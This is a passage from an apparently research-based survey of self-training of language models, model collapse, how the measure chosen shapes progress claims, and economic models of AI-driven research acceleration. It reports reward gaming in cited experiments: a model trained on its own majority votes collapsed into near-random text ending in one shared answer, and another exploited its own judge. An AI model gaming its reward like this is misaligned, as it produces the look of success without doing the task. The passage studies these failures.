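In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how errors in selection reduce the gain from a round of training. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on human solutions to programming problems plus 1,300 programs that the model had written. They varied the share of those programs that passed every test and scored the resulting models on 470 other problems.

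| Share of the model's programs that were correct | Gain on new problems, in points |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 25% | 1.9 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. If the same were true in the earlier example, where 70% of the selected answers were correct, training on them would produce about 70% of the gain from a perfect selection. Every run included the same human solutions, which may have limited the damage from wrong programs.

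Discarding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem made no measurable difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set, but including 25% wrong programs lowered the score by 1.6 points. Generating four times as many candidates raised the score by 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but made no measurable difference when they had to pass only half.

### Majority vote as a reward

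A model can grade itself simply by answering the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to set the rewards for RL, without an answer key. At each step, a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters gave 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to that problem and 0 otherwise.

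At first this worked about as well as RL with correct answers. At its peak, the model's average score on three held-out competition sets was roughly double its starting score. On the hardest training set, of about 17,400 problems, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps at three quarters of what ordinary RL eventually reached, then collapsed. The reward jumped as accuracy fell because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, and answers that all agree earn the full reward whether or not they are right.

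He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how majority voting changes a model. If $p_k$ is the share of answers that match the majority at step $k$, full optimisation against that vote would raise it to

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With $e^{1/\beta} = 2$, a majority of 40% would grow to 57%, 73% and 84% in three updates. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the majority is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof.

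This explains the early gains better than the collapse. If the majority answer to each problem never changed, accuracy would settle at that of the original model's majority votes, which is usually higher than its accuracy on a single attempt. Accuracy can fall far below that only if the majority answers change. The same parameters produce the answers to every problem, and giving the same answer to all of them can be an easier way to reach agreement than solving each one.

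He and colleagues tested majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Performance rose and then fell with all five, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Some rewards failed by favouring very short answers or repeated text. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority voting brought lasting gains only for Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions and then collapsed after 500 steps.

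Developers can avoid the collapse, but the remedies also limit how much the loop can improve the model. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak performance by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. Training only on the third of problems where the model's answers agreed most delayed the collapse. In He's experiments, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. Small sets seem safer because the model soon agrees with itself on every problem, so it has little reward to gain by changing further.

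For another of Shafayat's remedies, the team took majority votes from the original model once and kept them as fixed labels. Training was much more stable, and performance was about as good as with votes from the improving model. If each improvement had produced much better labels for the next, training on the updated votes should have given clearly better performance.

Checking an answer can work better than voting on it. He and colleagues had models judge their own solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle where checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Around step 200, the reward became less accurate as the model exploited its own judge, but the accuracy then recovered and performance kept improving.

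### How model-written data loses variety

Developers can also train a model on its predecessor's outputs. The best-known danger is model collapse, in which successive generations gradually lose what was rare in the original data.

Suppose 90% of documents are of one common kind and ten rare kinds make up 1% each. A model trained on them writes 100 documents in the same proportions, apart from chance. Each rare kind has a 37% chance of being absent from that sample. If each later model trains only on a sample of 100 documents from the model before it, a kind that disappears cannot return. On average, about six of the ten rare kinds remain after one generation, fewer than three after five and fewer than two after ten. Rare documents still make up about 10% of the total on average, but they come from fewer and fewer kinds.

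*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) brought this problem to wide attention. In its main setting, text from the latest model replaced the previous training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) objected that developers usually keep their old data and add to it.

The difference is easy to calculate for a model that only estimates an average. Let the first estimate have an expected squared error of 1, and let each later batch have the same size. If every new batch replaces the old ones, each generation adds a fresh error of 1, and the total after $n$ generations is $n$. If the batches accumulate, the $k$th batch is only one $k$th of the data, so it moves the estimate by one $k$th as much, and the total is

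$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

After ten generations, the error is 10 if new data replaces the old and 1.55 if it is added to the old. Keeping the old data therefore limits the damage, but the later models are still worse than the first. Unfiltered copies add no new information about the world, so accumulating them cannot by itself increase capability.

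### Filtered data and the judge's knowledge

A filter can add new information. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own images. When a filter removed poor images, the digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 originals, but without the filter they degraded badly.

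They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering moves the generator's estimates towards the judge's. Suppose the true value is 10, the generator's first estimate is 13, and the judge's estimate is 9. Filtering might move the generator's estimate to 11, then 10, then 9.5, and finally 9. The error first falls from 3 to zero and then rises to 1. A stricter filter changes how fast the estimate moves, but it still ends at 9. After several rounds of improvement, a developer might therefore keep filtering when the model has already started to get worse.

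The amount of data used in each round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that models retrained on a constant amount of reward-filtered data each round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount every round gave smoother and generally upward progress. One schedule doubled the data each round, so its steady gains would require rapidly growing resources.

Zhou's second experiment gives the clearest evidence that good data carries gains from one round to the next. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote complete computer games, and a filter kept those that started without errors in a game engine. As in STaR, each round began again with the original model and trained it on human-made games plus the ones that passed the filter. On kinds of games absent from training, the share that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%.

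The number of accepted games also grew, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with the same number of games from a later model. The result was 22.4% instead of 13.6%, which shows that the improved model wrote better training data. The first-round gain disappeared when they used a lenient filter that let most broken games through. Even with the strict filter, the third gain was smaller than the second. A game that starts is not necessarily good. According to a separate judge, the share of games that both started and matched their descriptions rose from 5% to 14%.

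A model's grades can also improve a successor's pretraining without replacing human text. According to Yang and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's developers used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings to filter the web. Training on the filtered text instead of unfiltered text raised scores by 12% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 24% on ARC, a set of science questions. The facts still come from people, but the successor may not be trained on useful pages that the grader rated too low.

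### Reasoning traces as preparation for RL

A model can be trained on the written reasoning of an earlier RL-trained model before it begins RL itself. Rahman and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned little from RL when it had few problems, unreliable labels or only majority votes. They fine-tuned it on about 43,500 mathematics solutions from OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only those with correct final answers. They fine-tuned a second version on the same solutions without the intermediate reasoning.

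Later RL brought substantial gains with only eight training problems, or with majority votes as the reward, when the reasoning was included, but little or no gain when it was left out. Additional pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger and extended them to RL in which 70% of the labels were wrong, but it could not replace the reasoning. One generation's RL can therefore raise the return to the next generation's RL, which must be true for the strongest claim about compounding to hold.

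The experiment covers only one such step, and the teacher was far larger than the student. It shows that a small model can catch up by learning from a stronger one, but a frontier developer needs the new model to surpass its teacher. The experiment also used the traces for fine-tuning, so the results do not show what effect the traces would have in pretraining.

Checking the final answer does not remove every error from the traces. Rahman and colleagues found that many of the Llama model's correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them. A filter based on final answers would keep these solutions, and the next model trained on them would learn the faulty reasoning along with the right answers.

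## How the choice of measure changes the answer

The same run of progress can look as if it is slowing, steady or accelerating, depending on the scale. This is easiest to see in a long task that a single mistake ruins. If the task has $n$ steps, and a model gets each one right with probability $p$ regardless of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. The length of task it completes half the time is therefore

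$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

A model that is right 99% of the time on each step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error, assuming errors are independent. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 138-step task, and at 99.9%, on a 693-step task. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of accuracy, but it removes nine out of ten errors, so the model can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

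Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Model | Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 34 | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 4 | 99.75% | 277 | 78% |
| 5 | 99.875% | 554 | 88% |

Each gain in accuracy per step is half the last ($r = 0.5$), while each gain in task length is about twice the last ($r = 2$). The gains are equal on a logarithmic scale of task length ($r = 1$). Success on the 100-step task rises by 23, 24, 17 and 10 points, so progress looks steady at first and then seems to stall.

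The table doesn't show how much compute it takes to halve the error rate. If errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, each halving would take 57 times as much compute under Qin's fit for pretraining. Each doubling of task length would add twice as many steps as the last, but the steps gained per unit of compute would fall by about 96% each time. Task length can therefore grow exponentially over time despite diminishing returns to compute, as long as the amount of compute used grows fast enough.

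### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this calculation to argue that tests made of short tasks can hide large gains in the length of task a model can complete. To see how well real models fit the calculation, they gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The model only had to look up each number and add it, without planning or outside knowledge.

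All but the smallest Qwen and Gemma models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to shrink, but the researchers tested at most four sizes from each family and did not fit a scaling law.

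The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The models had lost some accuracy by turn 100 even when the whole history was correct, so long inputs were part of the problem. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made next. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still got worse after seeing errors.

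When errors make later errors more likely, greater accuracy lengthens tasks by less. If the chance of a mistake at step $n$ is $\varepsilon n$ instead of a constant, the model has a 50% chance of completing about $\sqrt{1.39/\varepsilon}$ steps, and halving $\varepsilon$ raises that number by only 41%. Correcting mistakes has the opposite effect, and a model that repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they matter can work about ten times as long.

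Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL trains them to succeed at the task rather than to continue the pattern in the history. Another possible reason is that the history leaves out their earlier reasoning.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one reply. Without it, even very large models could not do more than six with 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, the accuracy per step would be 99.81%, 99.95% and 99.99%, differences that a test of single steps could hardly detect.

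Adding numbers is much simpler than most long tasks. If 30% of real projects need an idea that a model never has, its success rate cannot exceed 70%, however reliable it is at everything else.

### What the common measures count

Each of the usual measures of AI progress has a meaningful unit, but none of these is a unit of capability in general.

| Measure | What it counts | What equal steps mean |
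|---|---|---|
| Loss | Average error in predicting the next token | Equal proportional rises in the typical probability of the right token, on the same text |
| Benchmark accuracy | Share of a fixed set of problems solved | Equal numbers of problems, which may differ in difficulty |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Performance across many benchmarks | Equal gains under an assumed curve that links capability to scores |
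| METR time horizon | Human working time for software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate | Equal amounts of human working time |

The research organisation Epoch AI builds its index by assuming that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With $\alpha = 1$, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, as does going from 73% to 88%. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The zero point is also arbitrary. On an early version of the index, the frontier advanced by about 0.6 units a year, while on the current version leading models score around 150. The ratio of two models' scores therefore has no meaning.

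METR's time horizon has a true zero. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons at 50% success of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection.

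That figure was also twice the estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. Measured in hours, this single release added as much as all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it was one of about ten doublings since GPT-3.5. Both descriptions of working time are correct, but neither shows how much more capable the model became.

The choice of measure also affects whether progress appears to have sped up recently. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four metrics it examined. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on the index, starting in April 2024, and by 40% on the time horizon, starting that October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models. Benchmark designers were adding more tests of reasoning around then, which could have exaggerated the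 jump in the index.

### Loss levels and new abilities

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that pretraining loss is the best single guide to progress. Pachocki linked several levels of loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, to abilities that appeared at about the same time. The probabilities in the table follow from the losses.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
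|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written chains of reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 is small per token, but its effect on probability multiplies over a long text. The model with the lower loss would give a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 3.3 million times higher. This does not make it 3.3 million times better at mathematics, since a proof can be worded in many ways.

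Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The levels therefore only describe what happened, and they rest on three data points from models that also differed in their later training. The table also cannot establish that an ability appeared suddenly, because a model that slowly becomes more reliable at each step of a proof could go from almost never finishing to often finishing within a narrow range of loss.

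The share of reducible loss removed also depends on the floor, which nobody knows. If the floor were zero, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 16% of the reducible loss. With a floor of 0.5 it would have removed 37%, and with a floor of 0.65, 58%. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly near the floor, with each small reduction bringing a larger leap in intelligence. If so, a flattening loss curve would not show that progress in capability had slowed. But this prediction is hard to test without a separate measure of intelligence.

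The measure also leaves out gains from reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. Writing out intermediate steps makes a model much more capable without lowering the pretrained model's loss.

### Kaplan's objection

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan made with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

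| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss hardly changed, while Anthropic's version of Epoch's index rose by 22 points. Among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points on Epoch's index corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, at 80% success. If the same relationship held for Anthropic's version, a 22-point rise would correspond to tasks about 21 times as long. The change between the two models could therefore be described as no progress when measured by loss, steady progress by the index, or explosive progress by task length.

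The figures are consistent with the idea that pretraining matters. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher without the heavy RL that o1 and o3 received. In the chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss also scored higher after RL. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. Researchers studying compounding can therefore use loss to track how pretraining is progressing, but not to tell whether better pretraining is raising the return to RL.

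Loss is also hard to compare between developers because each uses its own text and its own way of splitting that text into tokens. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves, not their heights.

### Benchmarks and real work

Another objection is that benchmarks overstate what models can do at work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticises METR's chart for using a 50% success rate, which is too unreliable for most jobs. If errors are independent, a model that completes 12-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 4 hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 10 minutes 99% of the time. A stricter standard therefore greatly shortens the tasks one can safely delegate, but it doesn't change the growth rate, because the ratio between these lengths stays the same as the model improves.

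Naam's evidence in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) is more damaging because it also covers growth. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. From June to October, the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

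Part of the gap in level arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, though Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would delay a steady exponential trend without changing its rate.

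The slower growth is harder to dismiss because the data come from the work that matters most for self-improvement, and METR's tasks are less like that work. Still, staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate, and the data cover only four months. If the slower growth continues, benchmark trends will be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up its own development.

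### Claims that survive a change of scale

These disputes have a common source, which is that capability has no natural unit. Let $y$ be a model's capability on some scale and $\phi(y)$ its capability on another that ranks all models in the same order. Then

$$\frac{d^2\phi}{dt^2} = \phi'(y)\,\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} + \phi''(y)\left(\frac{dy}{dt}\right)^2$$

If progress is steady on the original scale, it accelerates under any rescaling $\phi$ that stretches the top of the range ($\phi'' > 0$) and slows under any that compresses it ($\phi'' < 0$). A claim that capability is growing exponentially is therefore incomplete without a unit and a reason for choosing it. Hours of work are a good unit for deciding what to delegate but a poor one for comparing mathematical insight.

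The same problem affects claims about how training stages combine. If RL adds the same number of points to a base model and to a better-prepared one, the better-prepared model has gained less on a logarithmic scale and more on a squared one. The interactions in the joint scaling laws hold for loss or pass@1, but some could shrink or change sign on another scale.

Claims about order hold on any scale that ranks the results the same way. On any such scale, the extra pretraining that left OLMo-1B worse after fine-tuning would still count as harmful. So would the third round of EvoCoT, which lowered scores, and the collapse of models that trained on their own majority votes. The best way to divide a budget also stays the same, because the same division scores highest. The growing share for RL in the chess experiments therefore depends less on the choice of measure than the size of the interaction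 behind it does.

A large change in the size of the gains over a narrow range of scores will also usually show up whichever measure is used, because most reasonable scales are almost linear over a short range. Each of ReST-EM's later gains in accuracy was about 0.4 times the one before. The ratios are nearly the same for the logarithm of the error rate, and they are 0.46 and 0.42 for its reciprocal, so the slowdown is clear on all three measures. Trends from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026 cover a far wider range, so conclusions about them can depend more on the choice of measure.

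Researchers can also avoid using a capability scale by fixing a goal and measuring what it takes to reach it. In the arithmetic experiments, the faster schedule more than halved the number of rounds needed to reach 10-digit multiplication, and that result does not depend on how multiplication is scored. Similarly, if a team needs eight weeks with a new model for a project that would have taken ten with the old one, the model has made that work 25% faster. Whether such speed-ups make progress accelerate depends on how much more work the next improvement takes than the last one, which the team can also measure in weeks.

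## The conditions for gains to feed on themselves across model generations

A developer can use a finished model to look for better ways to train the next one. If the next model is better at this search, progress could keep speeding up without more people or chips. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones tend to take more work. Progress accelerates only if the help from better models grows faster than the difficulty of improving them. Economists have turned this comparison into a formula, and estimates from 2026 fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

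### A loop in three steps

Progress here means growth in algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, which implies that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year.

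The formula combines elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with other inputs held fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input raises the output by 41%.

Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency and $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it improves. The model first assumes that only people do research. The elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to $A$, called $a$, measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. Past ideas can supply useful tools, but they also use up easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which a developer can do only once. If $a$ is below 1 and the research team stays the same size, the percentage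 growth rate of efficiency falls as efficiency rises.

History suggests that $a$ is well below 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) on computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. In each field, sustaining the same rate of progress took substantially more research labour over time.

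AI adds two steps to the model. With training compute fixed, higher efficiency produces a more capable model, and the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is $b$. A more capable model then speeds up research, and the elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to capability is $c$. A 1% rise in efficiency therefore raises the rate of improvement by $a$% directly and by $bc$% through the loop. The total elasticity is

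$$\varepsilon = a + bc$$

Acceleration sustains itself if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. A 1% rise in efficiency then raises the rate of improvement by more than 1%, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising even with a fixed number of people and chips. Fully automating the research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

The condition also avoids the problem of choosing a capability scale. A scale that doubles every percentage change in capability doubles $b$ and halves $c$, so their product stays the same.

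### Below, at and above the threshold

Suppose $a$ is 0.4, $b$ is 0.5, and efficiency first doubles in 12 months. The outcome then depends on $c$, the effect of capability on research:

| $c$ | Total elasticity | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 36 months | 146 months | 47 years |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 7 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |

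Each doubling takes $2^{1-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before. At a total elasticity $\varepsilon$ of 0.6, that is 32% longer. Efficiency still grows without limit, roughly as time to the power 2.5, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and a slight change in any elasticity would make it slow down or accelerate. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. These times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 7.7 years.

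Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that efficiency becomes infinite in finite time only if the feedback is treated as continuous. A developer has to build each improvement into a successor before the successor can contribute. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, and efficiency stays finite. Growth can still outpace every exponential if each generation improves on its predecessor by a larger factor than the last.

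Infinite progress in a finite time would require the rounds of improvement to shorten towards zero quickly enough. If they took two years, then one year, then six months and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though post-training can improve an existing model sooner. The elasticities would also change as researchers approached physical limits, long before progress became infinite.

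### Returns to research in the past

The effect of AI on research is the hardest part of the loop to measure. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine people, AI and experiments into a single quantity called research effort. Let $\lambda$ be the elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to research effort, and $u$ the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. Then $c = \lambda u$, and when $a$ is below 1 the condition becomes

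$$\frac{\lambda}{1-a} \times u \times b > 1$$

The fraction is the return to research, which equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when efficiency grows steadily. A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled the supply of AI labour, $u \times b$ would equal 1 and the outcome would depend only on the return to research.

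Past data can help estimate this return, because people supplied nearly all the research labour until recently. The first five rows below come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), and the last two from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The intervals are 90%, except for chess, where Tadepalli calculated a 95% interval from the published standard error.

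| Field | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | – | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Practice needed in reinforcement learning | – | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming | – | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Programs for solving logic problems | – | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Computer vision, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

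Chess has the best data of the fields Erdil's team studied, and its central estimate is below 1. Most of the intervals include 1. Tadepalli also lists a range of 1 to 4 from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) on several kinds of software.

Small differences in the return would have large effects. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives a return of about 1.4. They assumed that AI had taken over all research, that the first doubling of efficiency took 4.5 months, and that nothing else limited progress. Under these assumptions, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

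But the data behind these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in language models by counting published papers on language processing. That count misses relevant work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that produced the residual connections used in language models. Compute also grew rapidly throughout the period. If some improvements worked only because developers could train larger models, some of the gains attributed to research depended on added compute, and the return at fixed compute would be lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out progress in post-training, so the true return could be higher.

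### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a large increase in AI labour might achieve little if the number of experiments stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this using the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute, $\sigma$, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their relative price changes.

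If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute by designing and choosing experiments better. Acceleration then requires $a + \lambda > 1$ once AI can replace human researchers. If $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, however much AI labour a developer adds. The loop would then explode only if $a$ exceeded 1. In that case, a human research team of constant size could also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

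The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute.

Their other version assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, and each of these became more expensive. The estimate of $\sigma$ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts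 as an experiment.

The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Holding this ratio constant is a serious problem for a model in which it determines the number of experiments. The true ratio may also have been very different, since Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times as much as final training runs.

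Ho and Whitfill calculate an intermediate case, with $\sigma$ equal to 1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, the effective return is a third of the original estimate. It falls from 1.89 to about 0.6 for language models and from 1.26 to about 0.4 for computer vision, so neither is high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

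A ceiling on research effort could still allow a large temporary speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a $\sigma$ of 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The ceiling depends heavily on $\sigma$. With equal weights on labour and compute, the same formula gives a maximum speed-up of 32 times at 0.83 but only 2 times at 0.5.

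More efficient software could also let a developer run more experiments on the same chips. This would ease the bottleneck if small experiments were informative enough. It would not help if every useful experiment had to be as large as a frontier training run, because the number of such runs would stay the same. The scaling laws for pretraining show that developers can learn much from small runs, but the changes in RL ceilings show that developers who rely on short runs can pick the wrong method.

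### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to estimate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. For capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, converted to an exponential scale on which $b$ is about 6.5. The condition becomes

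$$1 \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

so $u$ must be above about 0.15. On this scale, $u$ is roughly the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if one more point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

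They estimate that the actual increase is about 9% per point, compounded, based on a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

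Even 9% may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. The survey also covered human work, which is only one input to research. If labour had a weight of one third in research effort, making it four times as productive would raise total effort by 59%, or about 3% per point.

But the threshold is uncertain too. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months, but nobody outside the company knows how much that added to total effort.

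The 9% is also an average over a period when AI went from giving little measurable help to giving a lot, so the most recent index points may have contributed more than the early ones. The calculation suggests that the loop was on average too weak to sustain acceleration over that period, but it is weak evidence about the latest models. Two of the calculation's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration a loose first draft.

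### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli's model replaces the single measure of AI progress with two. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. The model therefore does not assume that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can always replace an excellent one. Both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot do some essential tasks, people become the bottleneck. If AI can do more tasks but each copy needs as much compute as before, developers have to spread the same chips over more work.

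For efficiency, Tadepalli divided its logarithmic growth rate of 0.92 a year by the 0.86 rate for research staff, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the required 1. For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon and took the lengths of METR's test tasks as a guide to how research work is distributed. This calculation implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people. After removing the part of the trend that came from growing compute, Tadepalli found a return of 3.45.

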